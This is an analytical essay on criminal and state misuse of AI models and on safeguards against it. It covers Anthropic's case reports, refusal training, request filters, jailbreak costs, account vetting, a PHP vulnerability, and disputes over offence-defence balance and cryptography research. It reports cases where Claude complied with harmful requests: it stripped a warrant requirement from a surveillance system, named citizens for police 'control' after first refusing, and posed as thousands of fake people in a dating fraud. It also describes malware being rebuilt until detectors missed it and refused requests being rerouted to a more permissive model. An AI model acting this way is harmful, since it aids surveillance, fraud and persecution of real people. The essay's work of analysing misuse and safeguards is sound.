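A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist pursued 42 targets, broke into at least 14 and built a site where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Another group, which Anthropic connects to Russian state espionage, had AI agents test whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group's targets included more than 20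 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

Anthropic concludes that skill no longer separates states from small criminal groups, because both can use the same AI to do the work. But it also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic and the Cambridge researchers both found people using AI to do familiar things faster, and they differ mainly on how much the speed matters.

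### Surveillance and weapons

In Anthropic's cases, AI most clearly saved labour for governments. A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes the dossiers. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the platform, which runs on the agency's own computers with a local model.

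In China, one person used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians, work that once took teams of analysts. Another user, who knew no Arabic, had Claude write and translate messages in Syrian dialect to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters. Claude refused some requests. In one case it declined to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control".

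Six more cases involved conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write guidance software for a rocket. They test-fired one, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Freelancers in Russia worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. A researcher in China built software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

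The people who developed weapons were engineers who already had the hardware and knew how to use it, not amateurs who learned missile engineering from AI. AI gave them programming help that might otherwise have required a larger team. That could matter a great deal to a small armed group, and perhaps less to a government that employs thousands of engineers.

Anthropic's five biology cases are harder to classify, because the users were working scientists and the company does not claim that they meant harm. One user planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help people recognise a dangerous natural strain or create one. The models used in this case were among Anthropic's weakest, and the company estimates that they gave mostly clerical help.

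Producing a lot of propaganda can also achieve very little. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them. The propaganda that reached the most people went out through state media, which already had an audience.

### How both accounts can be right

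Hughes and colleagues studied the open criminal underground and excluded states and serious organised crime. Many of Anthropic's cases involve states or their contractors, who would have no reason to ask for tips on a public forum. The main forum sample also ends just as Anthropic's cases begin. The update overlaps with them by about seven months but is based on far fewer threads.

Better models probably explain less of the disagreement than they might seem to. Apart from one case of distillation, none of Anthropic's cases involved its most capable models, and by 2026 the forum users had Claude too. How people used the models seems more important. Some of Anthropic's users had built elaborate systems in which several agents worked in parallel and kept notes between sessions, while most forum users were asking for help with a script.

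Anthropic also picked its cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 criminals use AI and ten of them run campaigns in which agents do nearly everything. A researcher who studied 300 of the criminals at random would miss all ten about 74% of the time, even if the ten were as talkative as everyone else. A company that could see all the accounts would naturally write about the ten. Both reports would be accurate, and the ten might well cause most of the damage.

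Anthropic also studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most common activity was making tools for attacks, including malware, which occurred in 67.3% of the accounts. That is more technical than the typical forum discussion, as one would expect of accounts banned for hacking. The figure doesn't show how many of the tools worked or how many offenders Anthropic missed.

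Another reason Hughes and colleagues distrust company reports is that security firms gain from presenting a small experiment as a major threat. Anthropic has some incentive in the other direction, since each case it reports also reveals a failure of its own safeguards. But outsiders can't check most of the data, and they can't simply add up different companies' cases, because offenders move between services. Anthropic found one propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform.

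The forum study also has gaps. It doesn't cover private groups, and a criminal with a profitable method may keep it to himself. Hughes and colleagues reply that new methods have usually produced a visible trade in tools and tutorials, and that they found almost no such trade for automated attacks. This is a good argument about methods that people want to sell, but a much weaker one about methods used by a spy agency, or by a gang that earns more from extortion than it could from teaching.

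### What would have happened without AI

Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm someone causes with AI compared with what they would have done without it, but it can observe only what they did with AI. If ShinyHunters would have robbed the same software company without AI, but in two weeks rather than a few days, AI mainly saved the thieves time. If they would have given up without it, AI was responsible for the whole loss.

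In one fraud case, an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, which reassured suspicious users.

If one person could write 500 such messages a day, which is a guess, the studio would have needed about 340 people to replace Claude. Some businesses already hire low-paid staff for this kind of work, such as the "chatters" in the Philippines whom forum users mentioned when discussing paid sexual chat. So the scheme was possible without AI, but it would have cost more, and the studio might have run a smaller one or none. Mali's government could also have tried to buy a surveillance system from a foreign company, though the supplier might have charged far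 more or refused.

How much harm a model adds also depends on whether it is compared with no AI at all or with another company's model. When Claude refused biology requests on a platform that secretly resold access to it, the platform's developer arranged to send those requests to a more permissive model. A ban by one company may therefore prevent little harm, even where AI in general has added a lot.

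### Counting abuse images

Annual counts of harm are another way to look for an effect. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes one of the longer series, on child sexual abuse material. The table combines figures from several IWF publications and covers realistic AI-generated material. A report usually concerns one web page, which may contain many images.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
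|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 42 | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | – | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | – | 13 | 3,443 | – |

Whether AI-generated child sexual abuse material rose or fell in 2025 depends on what is counted. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts images and videos together and finds a 14% rise, to 8,029. Since 3,443 of those were videos, compared with 13 a year earlier, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF then found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

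Image counts can jump when analysts find a large collection. In 2024 they found 7,644 AI images, including some that did not look real, in 245 reports, an average of 31 per report, according to IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. The number of reports is less affected by large collections, but it depends on how hard people look. IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* explains that the charity relies on its own searches as well as on reports from the public, companies and police. More searching, or more public concern about AI, would raise the figures even if offenders made no more material.

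The difference between images and videos is therefore more informative than either total. In 2025, the number of videos found rose more than 260-fold while the number of still images fell. If better detection were the main cause, both should have risen, since the same organisation was looking for both. Most likely, models became able to make realistic video and offenders switched to it. A few large collections may account for part of the jump, but analysts are unlikely to have overlooked thousands of such videos in 2024.

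Better models can also make their effect harder to measure. Analysts used to recognise many AI images by an unnaturally polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says that this no longer works, because many now look as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that the charity's analysts often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the real victim it depicts. Analysts have presumably counted some AI images as photographs, so part of the fall in 2025 may not be real. AI accounted for about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF recorded that year, and the true share could be higher.

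The IWF attributes the growth to the tools' quality and to how easy they are to get and use, but its figures don't show how much each contributed. Making a tool work from a single prompt, where it once took technical skill, would raise the count even if its pictures looked no better.

Victims' own reports avoid some of these problems, because a child knows whether a picture of her is fake. In the first six months of 2026, children sent a British removal service 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software. More children may also have heard of the service. But the monthly rate of reports has roughly doubled, and the children did not have to recognise that AI had made an image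 for their reports to be counted.

### Why fraud is harder to count

Fraud victims usually can't tell whether AI was involved. The users of the dating apps could not tell Claude from the real people in the same list of profiles, and many probably never learned that they had been deceived. If one of them reported the crime, the police would most likely record it in their statistics as romance fraud, without noting how the fraudster wrote the messages.

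Comparing totals over time doesn't show whether AI caused an increase. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before it. But the price of cryptocurrency and the number of people who own it also change from year to year, and either could affect the number of scams. A better test would compare frauds that depend on fluent writing with frauds that don't. If AI were the cause, the first kind should grow faster.

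Prices may be easier to track than crimes. Hughes and colleagues suggest recording what forum sellers charge for fake nude images, since a rising price could mean safeguards are making the images harder to produce. But a price can also rise because more people want to buy, so researchers would also need a rough estimate of how many images are sold.

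## Safeguards in models and whom they stop

Developers can safeguard a model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers while it runs, and monitoring or vetting its users. The first safeguard can survive in a model that anyone can download, but the last two work only while the developer or another cautious company runs the model.

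### Leaving dangerous material out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering training data protects a model. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dangerous biology. A program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed and went straight into the training data. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest, while a milder one had a small language model check some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

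The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and performed no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this training, whereas protections that developers add after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

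These models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Both figures are a small fraction of those for Reflection's Beam. The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are a rough guide to what a weapon-maker could do. They also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information if someone included it with the question, though that person could presumably have read it without the model. None of the protections they tested held against every combination of attacks.

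O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much. They think the bigger obstacle for an attacker is collecting good training text, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require an expert. That would deter most lone criminals but not a government.

Filtering also seems to work only for precise facts that appear in a few documents. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. A romance fraudster needs a model that can write affectionate messages, and no developer could filter out that ability.

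This safeguard suits open-weight models best because the developer needs control of the model only during training. Its main drawback is that honest biologists get a model with little information about part of their subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could give trusted users a separate database of the missing material.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers use the preference methods described earlier to train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some recent biology results, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Astra scored 0.998 for responding safely to the most dangerous requests, up from 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But its score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978, which suggests that it refused about twice as many harmless requests in the test as Sol did.

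Some users disguise what they want. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on a set of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. A persistent attacker could still get past Astra. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The chance would be lower if the attempts were all alike, and higher if the attacker learned from each refusal.

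A company can also make its model refuse more readily for some users. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter setting that rejects most hacking requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and the company turns this setting on for accounts it considers risky. Other users can still get help with ordinary security work.

All this holds only if the developer alone can alter the model. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can cheaply remove most of its safeguards.

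### Filtering requests and answers

A filter is separate from the model. It checks what goes in and what comes out, and it can stop an answer partway through. The company can update it without retraining the model. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it.

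Anthropic's earlier filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that would refuse only 0.05%. A check that takes very little computation reads the model's internal state during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a slower, more accurate check. The new filters also assess each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless by itself.

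Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system in search of a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in the test. None of them found one. This is a strong result, but experts working outside the official testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

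A jailbreak that gets past the filters may also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on a test of difficult science questions. The model normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. An attacker who needs accurate chemistry might therefore get an answer but fail because it is wrong.

Even a filter that rarely interrupts anyone will mostly interrupt honest people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous and the filter catches 95 of them. If it refuses 0.05% of all conversations, it refuses 5,000, of which 4,905 are harmless. Many of the harmless ones would probably involve students, doctors and vaccine researchers. At the earlier rate of 0.38%, it would have refused 38,000 conversations.

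### Monitoring accounts and checking identities

One request often reveals little about the person making it. OpenAI warns that a user can do something harmful through steps that each look acceptable, spread across several sessions or accounts. Companies therefore also examine an account's history and ban people who seem to be planning harm.

A company can check who someone is before giving them access to a model's riskiest abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, while OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

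OpenAI's results show how much difference such access makes. Defenders often need a working demonstration that attackers could exploit a flaw to decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required one under its normal safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. In a separate test of advanced hacking, much of which fell outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests under Daybreak Blue.

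People lose out if they do legitimate work but can't get approval, perhaps because they are students or maintain free software in their spare time. OpenAI also admits that its checks can slow or stop honest work, including some that has no obvious connection with hacking. Monitoring reduces privacy too, since a company can't look for patterns in conversations without examining them.

Malicious users can also get hold of a vetted account. The activist who attacked European political parties, for example, was using somebody else's access to Claude.

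### How well the layers work together

Suppose that refusals, filters and account monitoring each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the same disguises work against all of them, one in ten does. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its filters so that they are less likely to miss the same requests.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. All four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack, although safeguards responded in every case (GAO, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026).

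The tests show that the leading services' safeguards could fail against people who kept trying, but are weaker evidence of how often this happens. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not rank the services. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, which GAO had not measured. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

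Better safeguards have at least made jailbreaks take longer to find. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The added time would deter someone acting on a whim more than a terrorist group.

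The differences between companies are even larger. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost under $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

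An attacker can choose the model whose safeguards are easiest to break, so a company that doubles its spending on safeguards may only send him to a competitor. This still helps if the best-protected models are also the most capable, because he has to settle for a worse one. FAR.AI says all the weaknesses it found have known defences that other developers already use. If so, getting the companies with the weakest safeguards to adopt those defences would probably prevent more misuse than further improvements at the companies with the strongest.

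A real criminal might pay more or less than these prices. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that current evaluations focus on the model and don't cover all the other layers, such as access controls and monitoring after release. A criminal might have to keep replacing banned accounts. But FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and expertise made jailbreaks much easier to find for some models.

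### Whom each layer stops

The table gives a rough judgement of how much protection each layer offers against four kinds of people. The first two kinds use a model on a company's computers. The last column covers governments and companies that train their own model or control somebody else's.

| | Casual user | Determined criminal | Holder of an open-weight model | State or developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
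| Filtered training data | Strong for specialised facts, otherwise little | Moderate, since he can look for the facts elsewhere | Moderate, until someone teaches the facts back | None, since it chooses the data |
| Trained refusals | Strong | Weak to moderate, depending on the company | Very weak | None |
| Filters on requests and answers | Strong | Weak to strong, depending on the company | None, unless he rents the model from a company that adds them | None |
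| Account monitoring and identity checks | Moderate | Moderate, since a ban costs him time | None, unless he rents it from a company that monitors use | None |

Protection gets weaker from left to right across the table, and the right-hand columns cover people who build AI specifically to do harm. Someone who retrains an image model to make abuse pictures is in the third column. A government that trains a system to track dissidents is in the fourth, and none of the safeguards in the table stops it.

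The people who control a model can switch off its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their hacking safeguards disabled, because it wanted to know what the models could do. Both broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A developer who wanted to attack a real network could also disable the safeguards.

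A government that depends on a private company's model has less freedom. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* mentions a dispute in which Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands to loosen safeguards on military use of its AI. The company's willingness to refuse protects people in such a case, but a government might be able to overcome that with new laws or find another supplier.

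### Whether safety can be built into a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers rely too much on making the model itself safe. Their 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, argues that an output is usually harmful only because of how somebody uses it, and that the model doesn't have information about that use.

Their main example is a phishing email. It might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. The wording could be identical to that of a genuine message, with only the attachment being malicious. The fraudster doesn't have to show the model the attachment, so the model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

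They say much the same about propaganda and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a true story and add the misleading part himself. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would mostly ask questions about ordinary laboratory work. This fits the later biology trial in which nearly 90% of the novices using AI reported no difficulty with safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should be placed where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, and social networks can look for fake accounts. If defences are placed there, testing a model before release should mainly be used to warn defenders what attackers will soon be able to do.

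They allow a few exceptions, such as child abuse images, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally also listed sexual images made without consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. A developer can still block all nudes, and they consider this a worthwhile trade-off for many companies. This suggests that the argument depends partly on how much legitimate use a block prevents, since blocking every nude inconveniences some users, while blocking every email would make the product nearly useless.

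Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the place where people use it, and he objects to blanket statements that rule out either. The two sides are fairly close in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse has some use, and that companies can monitor a closed model more easily than they can make it safe. An analyst who reviews hundreds of past requests has far more information than is available to a model processing a single request.

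I think their argument is right about fraud and propaganda, where the harmful request looks like thousands of honest ones. It is weaker when the request reveals its purpose, as a detailed question about making a nerve agent would. It also applies less to today's agents than to the chatbots of 2024. A chatbot writes an email without access to the attachment, but an agent has to read a company's files to steal them. The agent's user can still claim to be a security tester with the company's permission, so the developer would need to know who the user is.

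### What delay is worth

Safeguards that a skilled person can defeat may still prevent crimes by making people give up. The forum users who complained that jailbreaks stopped working within days seem to have been discouraged. OpenAI relies on the same effect against biological weapons. It expects that an attacker would need help with many separate problems, so one leaked answer would not be enough, and it describes its aim as "meaningful friction".

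The people who give up are probably the least dangerous. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a serious crime. Of these, 900 are unskilled and would succeed 0.5% of the time, while 100 are skilled and would succeed 5% of the time. Without safeguards, the unskilled group would commit 4.5 successful crimes on average and the skilled group 5. Safeguards that stopped all the unskilled people and none of the skilled ones would block 90% of the attackers but prevent only 47% of the successful crimes. That would still be a large benefit, but counting blocked users can make safeguards look more effective than they are.

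Safeguards on closed models also delay the skilled attackers, who may have to wait a few months until an open-weight model is good enough.

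## AI for defence and whether it keeps pace

A few months' delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to fix what attackers would exploit. AI can do much of this work. A company can have a model search the company's software for security flaws and write fixes, using the same skills that would let the model break in. But attackers have models too, so whether research makes people safer depends on which side gains more from better tools.

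### Why better bug-finding can help attackers first

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how this balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not.

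Suppose a program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders independently find D of them and fix every one. The number of flaws that the attacker can still use is, on average,

*usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N*

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
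|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. Better tools help both sides find more. This helps attackers until each side is finding half the flaws. After that it helps defenders, who eventually find almost all the flaws and leave attackers very little to use.

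An attacker often needs only one flaw, so the last few matter. If a system has 100 exploitable flaws and defenders have a 95% chance of fixing each one, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%. If they have a 99.9% chance of fixing each one, that chance falls to about 10%.

The attacker still has to find a flaw that the defenders haven't fixed. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and he has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the defenders have a 95% chance of fixing each flaw, he has a 39% chance of finding at least one he can use. If a better tool raises his chance of finding each flaw to 50% and the defenders do no better, his chance of finding a usable one rises to 92%. If the defenders also use the tool and their chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99.9%, his chance falls to about 5%.

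This pattern requires that a fix stops the attack and that defenders can eventually cover nearly every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, an average of 2 missiles get through when 10 face 10 interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100, so more investment on both sides leads to more hits.

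If attackers and defenders of software use similar tools, they may find the same flaws. That would help defenders, who would already have fixed much of what attackers find. But developers keep adding new flaws, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a prediction that AI will leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance much, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths don't measure the balance. If attacks became easier, for example, countries might spend more on defence, and the number of deaths could stay the same.

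### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run their own code on a web server without logging in. One arises when PHP runs out of memory while preparing internal data and later treats the unfinished data as complete. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that the flaws had existed for decades but that showing how to exploit them was at the edge of what people could manage. AI models made showing this much easier.

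A PHP developer noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, every possible repair had drawbacks, and work on a fix stalled. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security company auditing PHP with help from AI, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day.

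One coincidence is weak evidence that similar tools lead people to the same flaws. If they do, defenders should benefit in the long run, but attackers could also have found the flaw during the ten weeks before the fix came out. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*, Amazon detected attempted attacks before the flaws became public and did not know how the attackers had learned of them. These attempts may all have failed, since the head of the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, said there were no reports of exploitation before the fix.

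The release went badly. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and the security company Chainguard released repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time. An early fix is risky because attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw while most users are still waiting for the fix.

About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The low number is encouraging, but it is not entirely due to the defenders. The attack was harder to carry out on a real website than in a demonstration, and some break-ins may still be undiscovered.

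Many sites could not simply install the fix. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The formula above assumes that a flaw disappears once defenders find it, which is true only for people who install the fix. If defenders fix 99.9 of 100 flaws on average but a website's owner installs only half the fixes, about 50 flaws are still open on that site.

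The PHP team published fixes for some older versions, but only for people who can build the software themselves. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, gave all its customers, including those on free plans, filters against the known attacks. Such filters can protect a site even if its owner never updates its software.

The response to the flaws also did some damage. London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution, and Australia's cyber security agency took down the site that carried its advice. Hurried patching can also break things because there is less time to test a fix before installing it.

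### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, whereas someone who looks for flaws one at a time can't tell how many are left. An expert, or now an AI model, writes a mathematical proof that a program can never do a particular thing, such as write outside its own memory. A small, separate program then checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

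In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (code that many programs share). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude proved that 239 entry points in these libraries would not crash under stated conditions. It also found and repaired flaws that ordinary tests had missed for years. One appeared only when an image decoder received about 64 megabytes of data and had more than 2 gigabytes of memory available.

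Proofs favour defenders more clearly than bug-finding does. Anyone who obtains a list of flaws can use it, but a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw gives attackers nothing to exploit. Attackers could still learn from a failed proof, which may point to a real flaw, and they could run the same tools on software whose owners have never tried them.

Anthropic's proofs cover only particular properties of fairly simple programs running on a simulated computer with a type of chip that few phones or laptops use. Google DeepMind has since verified code closer to what people use every day. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the company's AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof to check the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, and flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

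Nobody can prove that a program behaves correctly without first defining correct behaviour. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. Attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's chatbot to change the email addresses. They didn't need a memory error, so a proof that there were none would not have stopped them.

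### The dispute over cryptography research

Some weaknesses take years to repair even after they are widely known. Encryption is the most important example, because many programs and devices rely on the same few methods.

AI's first well-known success against a new encryption method was easy to deal with. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, and the developers withdrew HAWK from an American standards process the next day. No system in use depended on HAWK, so the discovery helped defenders and did almost no harm.

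OpenAI and Anthropic then separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted only small teams that coordinate closely with it to do this work.

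There is a reasonable case for a pause, because a method of attack could leak in a day, while American and British officials hope to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption only by the start of 2031. An upgrade also can't protect messages that adversaries have already intercepted, and the NSA warns that they are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

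In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

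The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. Her reason was that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would mainly keep defenders from learning what somebody else may soon find. Cryptographers trust a method largely because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If people stop trying, there will be less evidence about which methods are safe.

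Goldwasser's argument seems strongest for research on the replacements. Defenders already know that they need to abandon the older methods, so a better attack on those would add little to the warning and might leak. But defenders urgently need to know whether the new methods are sound before they finish switching to them. Anthropic published research of this kind in November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the results pose no practical threat, but they lowered the company's long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards and raised its confidence in a related alternative.

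The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already choosing new encryption methods. He made an exception in case AI breaks all of them.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

Defenders can't patch people against a virus the way they patch software. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but it did not have permission to supply the American public until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore shorten a step that took only days.

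An attacker must also do slow physical work, and the laboratory trial with beginners suggests that much of it is hard to learn from a chatbot. But once the attacker releases a contagious pathogen, it spreads by itself while defenders are still testing a vaccine.

Defenders may not close this gap even with the better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

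Some biological defences, like software patches, can be put in place in advance. Cleaner indoor air and good protective masks reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen before. The main obstacles are cost and installation, so public money may help more than AI research would.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

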